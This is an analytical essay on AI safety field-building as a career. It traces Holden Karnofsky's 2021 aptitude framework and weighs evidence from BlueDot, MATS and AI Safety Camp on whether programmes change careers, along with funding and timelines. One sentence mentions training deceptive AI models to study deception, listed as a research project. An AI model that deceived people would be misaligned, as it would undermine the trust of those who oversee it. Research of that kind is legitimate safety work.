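# Karnofsky's community-building aptitude and field-building as a longtermist career

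## What did Karnofsky recommend in 2021?

Community building means bringing together people with shared goals so that they become more committed to those goals and find more ways to act on them. In June 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published career advice that included it among nine kinds of work that might improve the long-run future. Today this career consists mostly of recruiting, training and connecting people who work on AI safety, meaning technical and policy work to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. People in this career usually call it field-building.

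Karnofsky was writing for longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermism developed largely within effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell before moving to Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Effective altruists who wanted career advice usually went to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky offered his post as a second perspective, from someone who had spent much less time on the subject.

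The two perspectives were financially linked, because Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Robert Wiblin disclosed this when he interviewed Karnofsky at length about the advice in 80,000 Hours' August 2021 podcast *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*. Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's employer, also paid people to do community building, so he was partly describing work that it wanted to fund.

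### Aptitudes instead of paths

Karnofsky uses "aptitude" to mean a kind of work that a person can become good at and do across different jobs and causes. He lists nine: organisation building (such as management, operations and finance), political and bureaucratic work, research on core longtermist questions, communication, entrepreneurship, community building, software engineering, information security, and academia.

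80,000 Hours tended to recommend paths, each leading to a particular role on a particular problem. Karnofsky objected that progress on a path depends a lot on whether the right job is open. Someone who applies and gets nothing has learned little about what to do next. An aptitude is easier to test, because almost anyone can find some job in, say, project management, and after a while their raises, promotions and colleagues' opinions will show whether the aptitude suits them.

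In the interview, Karnofsky asked listeners to imagine two project managers. The first hopes to learn skills that will lead to a project management job at an effective altruist organisation. The second only wants to get good at project management and find out whether it suits them. Twenty years later, effective altruist organisations turn out not to need project managers, but a job nobody foresaw has appeared, perhaps at an AI company outside the movement, and it calls for a good manager. The first person's plan has failed, while the second has spent those years on the useful question of whether to stick with this aptitude or switch. The example is a little unfair to the first person, who might have become just as good a manager, but Karnofsky's point is about what each would have focused on during those years.

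Karnofsky admitted that the distinction between aptitudes and career paths is fuzzy. He considered academia a path, and had nothing to add for someone who wants to be an economics professor. Wiblin objected that deep knowledge of a field like biosecurity and the people in it does not carry over to other fields as easily as management skill does. Karnofsky accepted this for policy advisers but rejected it for managers. He added that many of the best AI scientists he knew had started out as biologists or physicists.

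Karnofsky acknowledged that the evidence behind the framework is thin. He told 80,000 Hours that justified empirical beliefs about career choice are hard to come by, and that he mostly looks at people who are doing great things and asks how they got there. Because this method starts from successful people, it can't measure how many others built an aptitude just as patiently and never found a use for it.

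### The community-building entry

Karnofsky's profile of the community builder covers networking (meeting many people and introducing them to one another), running events such as meetups, explicit recruiting, and helping newcomers learn, including by suggesting things to read. One form of recruiting he mentioned is online organising, where the organiser asks people to take small actions on an immediate topic, which makes them easier to reach about broader ones.

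His examples all came from effective altruism: the organisers of local groups, university groups and EAGx conferences, and many of the staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement.

Karnofsky assumed that most readers already belonged to a community, or knew a group of people, and could start right away by making introductions and organising meetups in their free time. If a small community starts to thrive, the organiser can look for funding to do the work full-time and try to draw from a larger population.

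Karnofsky found it harder to say what being on track looks like for this aptitude than for most of the others. His most concrete example was someone who runs meetups. Within one to three years, full-time or part-time, that person should have played a major role in organising a group of people who interact regularly. He had in mind double-digit regular attendance and "a handful of highly promising people", meaning people likely to devote much of their careers to longtermist work and to succeed at it. For someone who runs one-off events, he suggested looking at who comes, who comes back, and who recommends the events to others. More generally, organisers should have a strong sense of their audience and of what people get out of their work, and some especially promising people should be making heavy use of it.

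Attendance is easy to count, but judging members' promise means forecasting their careers, and one to three years is too short to check whether the forecast was right. The organiser usually makes this forecast and has an incentive to be optimistic. This weakens the main advantage Karnofsky saw in aptitudes, which is that people who don't share your unusual views can still tell you whether you are doing well. An outsider can see that a meetup is full, but will struggle to judge whether four of the regulars will matter to the long-run future. Karnofsky's signs also don't distinguish people the group changed from those who would have had the same careers without it.

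### The neighbouring aptitudes

A lot of what field-builders now do falls under other headings on Karnofsky's list. For instance, events management and recruiting appear under both organisation building and community building.

Organisation building means bringing generally useful skills to an organisation that needs them. Karnofsky suggested learning these almost anywhere, preferably at a small, growing organisation, and judging progress by ordinary job performance, above all by whether close colleagues would give a glowing reference. A communicator takes existing ideas to a particular audience. Karnofsky suggested starting with a type of person the communicator understands better than most longtermists do. Any job that involves talking to such people is suitable, whatever the subject, and he thought two or three years would give a good indication of aptitude.

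Karnofsky was more cautious about entrepreneurship, by which he meant building an organisation that could carry on after its founder left. He thought someone with no burning desire to create a specific organisation should probably wait. For founders, he considered reasonable finances, no clear disasters and some success at attracting talent good signs in the first couple of years. After that, whether the organisation is going well becomes "a big judgment call".

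A person can practise all three outside the movement and succeed by conventional standards. Community building, as Karnofsky described it, is tied more closely to longtermism, because it is judged partly by whether other people take up longtermist careers.

Today's jobs mix the four. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on the Coefficient Giving team that funds the work, says she thinks it suits people with some combination of entrepreneurial drive, social skill, operational strength and communication ability. Running programmes and events draws mainly on the first three, and producing content mainly on the last. In *Our new series on building skills* (2024), 80,000 Hours credited Karnofsky's post as part of the reason for its new focus on skills. Its list of eight skill sets has entries for organisation-building and communicating ideas, but none for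 community building.

### Why he did not rank the nine

Karnofsky expected readers to ask which aptitude does the most good, and answered that variance within aptitudes "probably mostly swamps" variance between them. He thought someone with a rare talent for any of the nine probably has an enormous expected impact, and someone barely hanging on to a job has less, even if the job looks important on paper. In the interview he said that, given almost any two aptitudes from the list, he would rather have a good person at one than an okay person at the other. He did not extend this to every career, and he warned people off those such as acting, where far too many people want the same jobs.

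He drew two rules of thumb from this. One was to "minimize N", where N is the number of people whose skill at an aptitude is more in demand than yours, which means choosing work you'll succeed at. Karnofsky did not spell this out, but the rule implies that if few capable people go into community building, a fairly good organiser may have a much smaller N there than in research, where the competition is stronger.

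The other rule was to take your intuitions and feelings seriously, even though Karnofsky did not think people's instincts are usually correct. He thought that most good careers involve a lot of experimenting and changing course, and that people learn faster when they follow what excites them. When people asked him about a job they had chosen only because they had calculated that it would have more impact, he generally told them to take the job they would enjoy and do well instead.

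He then discouraged readers from taking advice, by which he meant making a radically different decision because of what they imagine a particular person would want. An adviser knows very little about a stranger's personality, network and feelings. In the interview, he guessed that the person making the decision has 99% of the relevant information.

Karnofsky never ranked community building above or below research. He believed that some aptitudes do more good than others at the same level of success, but he called any guess of his about which ones "pretty wild", and thought it would depend heavily on his current views about causes and on a world that could change quickly. People who would be about equally good at community building and at direct work (research, engineering or policy work on the problem itself) need the ranking he declined to give, because the variance within each aptitude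 doesn't help them choose between the two.

### Helping from any job

Karnofsky also wrote for people whose aptitude never leads to a longtermist job. Much of what he suggested to them is informal community building. They can talk about longtermist ideas with friends without being pushy, host or attend events to make them better for newcomers, and tell the community plainly when something about it puts them off. Someone whom non-longtermists admire is also a useful role model. He mentioned donating and raising children as well.

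Karnofsky put particular weight on being ready to switch jobs. A successful person in an unrelated job may hear that their skill has become important, and that using it means a large pay cut and perhaps a move to another city. Most people are too comfortable to say yes. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that someone with the savings, connections and frame of mind to accept has a higher expected impact than someone barely holding on to a job that everyone in the movement envies. In the same conversation, he compared longtermism to a young organisation that does not yet know what to ask of new staff, so he was not calling for growth at any speed.

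### Two objections from readers

One commenter wrote, about six months after reading the post, that it had probably hurt their plans more than it helped. They had concluded from it that they could carry on more or less as before, with a bit more attention to some aptitude. They now thought this put general skill-building ahead of the goal, and that it would be better to ask what has to happen in the world, work out which skills would help, and build those. The commenter accepted that aptitudes are a safe frame for a broad audience, but thought exceptional people should pursue the goal more directly and take bigger risks. They also warned readers to be suspicious of any advice that leaves them doing what they had already planned.

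That last warning is fair, because Karnofsky told Wiblin that he often just gives people permission to do what they wanted to do anyway. But he still considers the goal. He would tell someone with two exciting job offers, one of them in AI, to take the AI job, and he advises people who are very good at what they do and no longer growing quickly to find a way to work on AI. He and the commenter disagree about how long to focus on skill before turning to the goal, and waiting does more harm the sooner powerful AI arrives. *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)*, a worksheet for students at a Stanford conference on existential risk, keeps the framework but changes the order. Participants first name the most important problems and the skills needed to solve them, and only later consider their own strengths.

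The other objection came from a forum user called Linch, who doubted that long preparation is what leads to success. Many of the big successes Linch could think of came from short, very intense efforts by people who saw an opening and dropped everything: early cryptocurrency traders, amateur forecasters during the pandemic, and fairly junior people in AI safety. Linch expected the critical period for longtermists to look similar, with success going to generally competent people who are willing to do urgent work outside their specialism.

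Karnofsky agreed that people can succeed in new and neglected situations after investing much less time, and he counted AI safety research at the time as one of them. But he doubted that this would hold reliably for the things that matter most to the long-run future. In a crisis, he expected many opportunities to be open only to people who had spent years preparing, such as senior people in AI companies and governments, people who know how to run large projects, and people with large audiences or networks. He did not think people need to practise dropping everything. He conceded that moving into an area where people can reach the top quickly could be an excellent choice.

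Community building fits both sides of this exchange. Karnofsky lists a large network, which takes years to build, among the assets for a crisis, but he also estimates that an organiser can have a promising group going within one to three years.

### From longtermist groups to AI safety

In 2021, community building meant drawing people into a movement with a worldview. The month after Karnofsky's post, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals to grow "the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future". It hoped that effective altruism and longtermism would become routine parts of intellectual conversation. A year later, it had received 93 applications and given out more than $5 million.

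The same funder, Open Philanthropy, had dropped both effective altruism and longtermism from the name of the team responsible for this work by the time it published its page *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. Two programmes have replaced the 2021 call. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is specific to AI, while Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* covers more subjects, so the older kind of community building still gets funding. Coefficient Giving has kept the same team and divided its work between an AI fund and a broader one. Asya Bergal describes the team as now mostly focused on AI.

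Field-building, which Coefficient Giving calls capacity-building, means recruiting, training, connecting and funding people to work on a problem, here AI safety. *Building the field of AI safety*, Gertler's April 2026 career review for 80,000 Hours, gives examples that include writing and teaching a curriculum, matching newcomers with mentors, managing researchers, and planning events. A field-builder does not need to persuade anyone of longtermism. For example, the Tarbell Fellowship, which Gertler includes, trains journalists to cover AI, and a journalist can do that well without any view about the distant future. Karnofsky's "handful of highly promising people" were likely longtermists, but a field-builder is looking for people who will go on to do useful work on AI safety for whatever reason.

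The way of getting started that Karnofsky described still works. Gertler recommends organising a talk or a casual dinner as a first step, and notes that MATS, now a leading fellowship for AI safety researchers, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students.

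## How much difference does field-building make?

People who recommend field-building usually start from the multiplier argument, the claim that an hour spent bringing in others can yield more than an hour of direct work. In March 2026, Asya Bergal gave the example of choosing between spending a little time on direct work yourself and using that time to get an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of their life. The second option is probably better, because it almost doubles your lifetime impact.

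The example takes the hard parts for granted. The friend says yes, would not have switched without you, and gives up nothing of value. Real programmes can't count on any of this, so it helps to write their effect as a product:

*people reached × share whose careers changed because of the programme × (value of the new career − value of the old one)*

Programmes can count the people they reach, although "reached" may mean anything from watching a video to spending three months on research. The share whose careers changed because of the programme is much harder to measure, since nobody can see what participants would have done without it. People who sign up for an AI safety course are mostly interested in AI safety already, and some of them would have found another way into the field.

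The value of the change is just as hard to estimate. If someone would have joined the field a year later anyway, recruiting them adds only one year of work. If they leave a good job in public health, that loss counts against the gain. And if they beat a nearly equal candidate to a job, the employer gains little. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes the difference between candidates as often significant, because some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, few of whom have what the employer wants.

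Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without MATS. He also credited personal grants, encouragement from people in the San Francisco Bay Area, and philanthropic seed money. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams with a mentor, list two Apollo founders among their alumni. If Apollo needed all of this help, each helper can truthfully claim credit for the whole organisation, and a funder who adds up the claims will count Apollo several times. A funder can also undercount. If either of two student groups would have recruited someone without the other, neither made a difference on its own, though the two together did.

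### The BlueDot calculation

80,000 Hours applies the multiplier argument to BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses. By its count, BlueDot, with a team of seven, had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now had full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours assumes the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field, and so credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers, which is about 14 per staff member.

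Nobody measured the 10%, and the result is proportional to it. If only 1% of the 1,000 would not have joined without BlueDot, it is responsible for 10 careers, or 1.4 per staff member. The calculation does not use the larger figure of 7,000.

If a recruit's career is worth as much as the one a staff member would have had, seven staff break even at seven careers, a low bar of 0.7% of the 1,000. But 80,000 Hours says that the best people in the field are considerably more productive than their peers. If BlueDot's staff would have been five times as productive as the average recruit, the break-even share rises to 3.5%.

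The calculation also counts each recruit as a whole career gained. Suppose 100 people would have joined anyway and BlueDot got them there six months sooner. That is 50 extra years of work, against at most about 35 years of staff time if seven people had worked there since 2021. BlueDot would still have gained more time than it used, but the ratio would be far below 14 to 1. If it sped up only ten people, it gained five years, far less than the staff time it used.

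The staff figure is already out of date. BlueDot Impact's *About us* now lists a team of 20, more than 10,000 people trained and $71 million raised. Dividing the same 100 careers by 20 gives five each, which is a little unfair because new staff have had no time to affect anyone's career. 80,000 Hours acknowledges leaving out course facilitators, alumni who will join the field later and alumni who will leave it, but still considers 100 a reasonable approximation. The estimate also doesn't account for funding, some of which could have paid for direct work.

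### Are there really 1,000 of them?

The figure of nearly 1,000 looks odd next to the best-known estimate of the field's size. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. If both numbers were right, about nine in ten people in AI safety would have taken a BlueDot course.

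Much of the mismatch probably arises because the two figures count different people. McAleese listed a little over a hundred organisations and estimated each one's headcount by checking team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then making what McAleese calls an intuitive guess. The lists leave out the think tank RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours. A BlueDot graduate who works on AI policy at RAND could therefore be counted in the 1,000 but not in the 1,100. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought dozens of organisations were missing, and McAleese replied that the ones the reader named had not turned up in the search.

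Another reader noticed that the figures for past years had risen a lot since McAleese's 2022 version, and suggested the latest count might be 50–100% too low. That would put the field at roughly 1,650 to 2,200 people. McAleese attributed some of the rise to a simpler method, which assumes every organisation has always had its current headcount. In October 2026, BlueDot Impact's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, spoke of "two to three thousand people" working full-time on making AI go well.

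On Erwan's figure, BlueDot's alumni would make up a third to a half of the field. That is plausible for a free course that so many people have taken, but some of them may have had AI safety jobs when they enrolled, and BlueDot can't take credit for those careers. BlueDot's own claims are hard to reconcile. On its course page, *Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot Impact puts the number of trainees now working on AI in the "100s", but elsewhere it advertises that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. If all 10,000 people trained counted as graduates, that would be 2,500 people, about as many as Erwan counts in the entire field. BlueDot must mean fewer people by "graduates" than by "people trained", or count jobs outside AI safety as "impactful roles", perhaps including jobs in biosecurity, which it also teaches.

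### What people say influenced them

Bergal's main evidence that programmes change careers is a pair of surveys by her team at Coefficient Giving. Eli Rose ran the first with Claire Zabel in 2020 and invited people who were doing longtermist work or interested in it. In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers.

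In one question, respondents had to name the four most important influences on their career, without a list to choose from. Some gave answers like "my partner", but 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25% of respondents, followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), the EAG and EAGx conferences (12%), and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk (11%).

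Bergal acknowledges several weaknesses. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do field-building. Respondents also knew that a funder was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data. The answers also mostly capture influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

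The survey's date matters a lot for anyone deciding what to fund or join today. Bergal names MATS and BlueDot among her team's biggest grantees, but only six people in the survey named MATS and five named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, BlueDot's early offering. The low counts aren't evidence against either program, since both were new at the time, but they do mean that the 60% mostly reflects student groups, career advice and conferences.

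A bigger problem is that the team surveyed only people who had joined the field or were on their way in, so it has no answers from people who left or who went to one meeting and never came back. A university group that put off ten good students for every one it recruited would look excellent in these results. Even people who joined and named a group as a top influence weren't necessarily saying that they would be doing something else without it, so the 60% can't be used in the formula as the share whose careers changed. An 80,000 Hours article cites the survey as evidence that field-building works. 80,000 Hours is a grantee and was the second most common answer in the survey, and Bergal commented on a draft of the article.

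Her testimonials come closer to answering the counterfactual question, because she asked people which influences had made the difference. She describes the selection as to some extent cherry-picked, so the testimonials can't show how common such stories are, but they do show how much the size of the effect varies, even between people whom a survey would count equally as successes. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Nanda credits, among other things, a student group and a call with 80,000 Hours that provided contacts and a push to explore. If those were decisive, they changed Nanda's whole career. Knowing people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety led Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, to take it seriously about six months earlier, by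 Brewer's own guess, and that led to a summer fellowship.

### Following participants afterwards

A few evaluators have tried to track what participants go on to do. Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research published an assessment of AI Safety Camp in January 2024. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, though Holton investigated independently.

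Arb looked up the publications of 101 people from three camps. Excluding work from the camp project itself, 21 had published on AI or AI safety afterwards but never before. Holton then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction. Of the 24 people who answered Arb's survey, four called the camp pivotal and another eight said it had nudged them along a path they were already on. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate is four out of 249, or 1.6%.

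The rate for the same camp ranges from 1.6% to 20.8%, depending on the method. Holton settled on 5–10%, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. This was surprisingly high to Holton, who had expected almost everyone to be on the way into the field already.

Holton's percentage can't be compared directly with the 10% in the BlueDot example, because Holton's is a share of everyone who attended, while 80,000 Hours' is a share of those who ended up in the field. The closer comparison is eight of the 21 new authors, or 38%, which would suggest that 10% may be a low estimate. I would not apply the 38% to BlueDot, though, because a research camp with a mentor requires much more of people than an online course, and the count of eight depends on a subjective reading of 21 CVs.

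MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. In 2024, it reported on responses from 72 alumni of its first four cohorts, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If none of those who didn't reply were working on it, the overall share would be about 36%. MATS now advertises that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security.

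These figures show where people ended up, but not how much MATS changed their paths. When it asked about publications, 78% said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. The combined figure doesn't show how many chose "probably", and MATS could have led to someone's paper without changing their career. 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests they were already keen. When MATS asked a later cohort what they might have done that winter instead, allowing more than one answer, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% a job at a technology company that doesn't work on alignment.

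When alumni also told MATS how it had helped them get jobs, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers recognise. Better skills add to what the field can do, whereas better credentials may just change which applicant gets the job. They can also save employers time in finding good applicants.

Only one of the 72 respondents was working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. In the comments on Bergal's article, someone from MATS said its longer-term career data showed a much less lopsided split, with eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. Later cohorts may explain part of the gap, but it would also appear if people who leave safety work tend not to answer surveys about it.

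People who think capabilities work is harmful would count such a career change as negative. Another commenter said that, loosely speaking, earlier efforts to build a community around existential risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those count, the commenter thought, field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the AI companies should also credit it with the movement that worries about catastrophic risk. She thinks that without both, the world would be facing the same risks with less awareness and less time to prepare. Alumni data can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what would have happened without the movement.

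### What a better study would look like

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published cost-effectiveness models that it had commissioned to help it choose between field-building programmes. It called them "a starting point for discussion, not a final verdict". The Center's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* states that its modellers filled in most assumptions second-hand after "a short moment of thought". The models help show which assumptions matter, but they can't supply the missing measurements.

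No one appears to have published a controlled study of an AI safety field-building programme, or even a comparison between its participants and the applicants it rejected. The comparison would not be very hard to make. MATS already scores many of its applicants, and a programme could check a few years later whether people who narrowly got in are more likely to work in AI safety than people who narrowly missed out. Much of the information about where people work is public. A lottery among borderline applicants would provide stronger evidence, because chance would decide who got in.

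Either design would have limits. Cohorts are small, so several programmes would probably have to pool their data. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, and the strongest participants may benefit more, or may need the programme less. Some rejected applicants would also join a different fellowship, so the estimate for each programme would understate the programmes' combined effect. Still, either design would replace the assumed 10% with a measured estimate. MATS's job advertisement *Impact Analyst* sets "counterfactual, marginal impact — not raw outcome counts" as the standard for the role.

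## Should someone who could do direct work choose field-building instead?

Asya Bergal thinks many of the current marginal hires at larger AI safety organisations could found a field-building organisation, or join a top one early enough to help set its strategy, and would do more good there. Marginal hires are the people an employer would have turned away if it had slightly fewer places. The employers she lists include METR, which tests what AI systems can do, the research nonprofit Redwood, the policy institute GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams.

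Bergal's claim is much narrower than a call to leave research. It excludes the researchers METR or Redwood would least want to lose, and the alternative she offers is a small number of influential field-building positions. She has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work and presents her claim as an intuition. In 2021, when she split her time between technical grants and field-building grants, she thought the field-building team was several times more impactful, maybe ten times. She now thinks opportunities in technical grantmaking look significantly better than they did then, but she still considers field-building "massively underrated".

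Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood and so employs some of the people in question, told Bergal that he didn't know how many of them could do what she describes, but that anyone who could should strongly consider it. He also compared Redwood, which does safety research, with MATS, which trains people to do it. He found it very unclear which had done more for the field, but thought MATS looked at least competitive.

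Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that people underrate field-building and added that those doing direct work should spend more of their time on it. This is a much smaller sacrifice for a researcher than changing careers, and it doesn't require any talent for founding organisations.

### The shortage of generalists

Bergal's claim is more plausible if field-building organisations can't find good staff, and they say they can't. Kairos, which supports student AI safety groups, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 and only around 300 people for other work. 80,000 Hours reports the estimate and adds that Kairos's own Pathfinder Fellowship, which teaches students to run AI safety groups, has mostly produced aspiring researchers. There is a shortage of generalists, who can run a programme,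 manage staff or start a new project.

Hiring is better evidence of a shortage of organisers than the ratio of almost seven to one, because the field may need many more researchers than organisers. One round of a policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run the fellowship drew only a few qualified applicants. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because 80,000 Hours counts every application for the fellowship but only the qualified ones for the job. Kairos and Constellation were also trying to fill field-building jobs that spring. 80,000 Hours says that leaders across the field broadly agree with Bergal, but it doesn't name them or say how many it asked.

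In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, reports that applications were growing 2.2-fold a year from prospective mentors and 1.8-fold from prospective fellows, while the number of researchers entering the field was growing only 1.25-fold. After three years at those rates, nearly six times as many people would be applying to be fellows, but only about twice as many would be entering the field. Kidd concludes that the main constraint is a lack of training programmes and founders.

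Applications measure interest, though, and an applicant may be far from ready to do research. The figures would look the same if MATS had plenty of capacity but few good candidates. Kidd acknowledges an obvious conflict of interest and calls the article "a lot of hot takes" with less evidence than he would like.

Kidd's explanation for the shortage partly undermines Bergal's argument. He supports her in saying that research brings more status in AI safety, and often better pay and access to advisers, so people who could found organisations become researchers instead. But he also thinks the people most worried about AI tend to be sceptical, risk-averse and fond of theory, which makes them poorly suited to starting organisations. If so, fewer of METR's and Redwood's marginal hires would make good founders than Bergal hopes.

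A critic of Kidd's article replied that the founders of the field's best organisations wrote a lot and worked out their own picture of the problem while running them. The critic wants people to show good strategic judgement before they start an organisation, either by publishing or through long mentorship from someone who has it. Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas on others but doesn't think this requires original research. I find the critic more persuasive, because a training programme that misjudges which skills matter can carry on for years with happy participants and a satisfied funder, whereas a company soon loses money if it gets its customers wrong. Someone who could do direct work would probably learn things from a year or two of it that they would need as a founder.

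### Direct work also builds the field

Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, told Bergal that a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub, at a retreat for student AI safety groups, was probably decisive in getting his current job. Field-builders can take credit for the retreat, but Kaufman needed to meet someone there who ran a research organisation, as Shlegeris did.

People in direct jobs also build the field in more ordinary ways. 80,000 Hours points out that an academic can teach or train dozens of students while spending most of their time on research. Its policy example is SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that probably introduced many policymakers to AI governance. These effects aren't automatic. For example, an academic who doesn't care about mentoring won't develop much talent. Bergal accepts that direct work can also attract people by showing that there is something important to do.

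Recruits then need supervisors and projects. At MATS, applications from mentors were growing faster than those from fellows, so the number of willing mentors may not be the main constraint there. But most of those mentors had something useful to offer only because they had spent years doing research.

Another, more selfish argument for direct work is that it usually builds better career capital, meaning the skills, reputation and contacts that help someone get a good job later. According to 80,000 Hours, direct work allows for deeper expertise, produces papers or policies that other employers can look at, and tends to come with more guidance from senior colleagues. Field-builders advance faster if their project takes off, and they get to know a lot of people in AI safety, but a strong reputation in a field of a few thousand people is less useful to someone who may want to leave it.

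### How Karnofsky's emphasis changed

In 2021, Karnofsky declined to rank community building against research, and he hasn't published such a ranking since. But what he is enthusiastic about has changed a lot.

In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said longtermists did not have a long list of things they were confident they wanted people to do, so he compared longtermism to an organisation too young to raise a lot of money and hire a lot of people. He also said there was far more money than people who could use it well. He was happy to keep funding community building and field-building in the meantime, because those grants earn a kind of return by creating more projects to fund later.

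By 2023 Karnofsky could list eight kinds of job for people worried about advanced AI. One was "meta" careers, which help other people learn about the issues, gain skills and find useful jobs. He said little about these and much more about alignment research and information security.

In July 2025, after joining Anthropic, Karnofsky recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He listed 39 concrete projects, such as training deceptive AI models to study deception. He said people in AI safety used to have two main options, theoretical research or some mix of awareness-raising and community building, and it was very hard to tell whether either was working. With community building, he said, "you don't really know who got into the community and how and why". Now, he said, a newcomer can join an organisation, get a manager and a defined problem, and find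 out whether they solved it. He thought most people would find this healthier and more fun.

Karnofsky never says he rejects field-building. When Wiblin asked him about overrated work, he answered "Not in a really big way". He suggested that federal policy might be getting slightly too much investment, and doubted that more public talk about how scary AI is would achieve much. His doubt about public talk is relevant to one part of field-building, the articles and videos that introduce AI risk to new audiences, which Bergal would like more of. Karnofsky didn't mention training programmes, fellowships or student groups.

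The long list of projects helps the case for field-building, because Karnofsky worried in 2021 that there were too few tasks to give people, and now there are plenty. He said of alignment research that "we should just shovel people into it", which requires field-builders to bring those people in.

He disagrees more clearly with Bergal and Kidd about founding organisations. He said that five years earlier, funders had most wanted people who could start an organisation, but that he would now tell most people to look at existing organisations with job openings and find one they like. He recommended choosing between promising options by personal fit, as he had in 2021.

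Karnofsky has a very large financial interest in Anthropic because his wife is a co-founder and its president. Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is probably far larger now. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, an amount worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's November 2026 share offering. That implies they hold about $20 billion each on average before any giving. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people shouldn't trust him and should look at his arguments instead. Anthropic hires for many of the projects he listed, so his interests favour direct work, just as Bergal's and Kidd's jobs favour field-building.

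### What if AI takes over the research?

Field-building pays off later than direct work, so it loses more value if human researchers soon stop being useful. In March 2026, a commenter on Bergal's article guessed that perhaps half of the people who started on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with the best AI systems at AI research, and said they would already put less effort into the early stages of recruitment.

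Kidd shares part of this worry. In replies to comments on his article, he said he expected AI to increasingly replace or supplement the hands-on empirical researchers whom MATS mostly trains. 80,000 Hours thinks the social and entrepreneurial skills that field-builders develop are hard to automate, and that AI progress will probably make them more valuable. If both are right, AI threatens the jobs of many people whom field-builders recruit sooner than it threatens field-builders' own jobs.

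When another reader asked about timelines, Bergal answered that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. She thought short timelines counted mainly against work with much younger people. A year is quick for a career change, but that delay matters a lot if only a few years are left.

Suppose a field-builder's recruits become useful at the end of the year they join, and are then as good at research as the field-builder would have been. To match the direct work they gave up, the field-builder has to bring in two people, spaced evenly, who would not have joined otherwise. If human research stays useful for ten years, the field-builder has nine years to find them. If it stays useful for only two, the field-builder has to find both in the first year, because anyone who joins in the second will be too late to contribute. Some field-builders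 could still manage that, but the typical marginal hire at METR might not, especially if they spend half the year raising money.

Another reply to the commenter was that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and most comes from helping others understand the situation and building tools that might help governments and companies coordinate. The commenter answered that people who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, but conceded that this worry applies much less to policy and communications.

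I think this exchange is more relevant to whom field-builders should recruit than to whether they should recruit. If the commenter is right about research, a new fellowship for junior researchers is much less valuable than it looks, while programmes for experienced managers, policy staff or journalists lose less of their value. Fellowships train about seven researchers for every non-researcher, so they concentrate on the people the commenter is most worried about. The same concern affects the choice between a research job and a field-building job, because AI may overtake the research job itself. The advantage of the research job is that an experienced person can be useful in it next month.

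### Has the Anthropic money arrived?

Another commenter on Bergal's article expected donors from Anthropic to bring AI safety so much more money that good people and projects would become scarcer than funding. Karnofsky described a similar imbalance among longtermists in 2021, though the sums are now much larger.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Canelakes estimates that, at the offer price, the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts come to roughly $136 billion, excluding the founders' pledge. Bergal's team gave away a little over $150 million in 2025, so 1% of the $136 billion would cover about nine years of grants on that scale.

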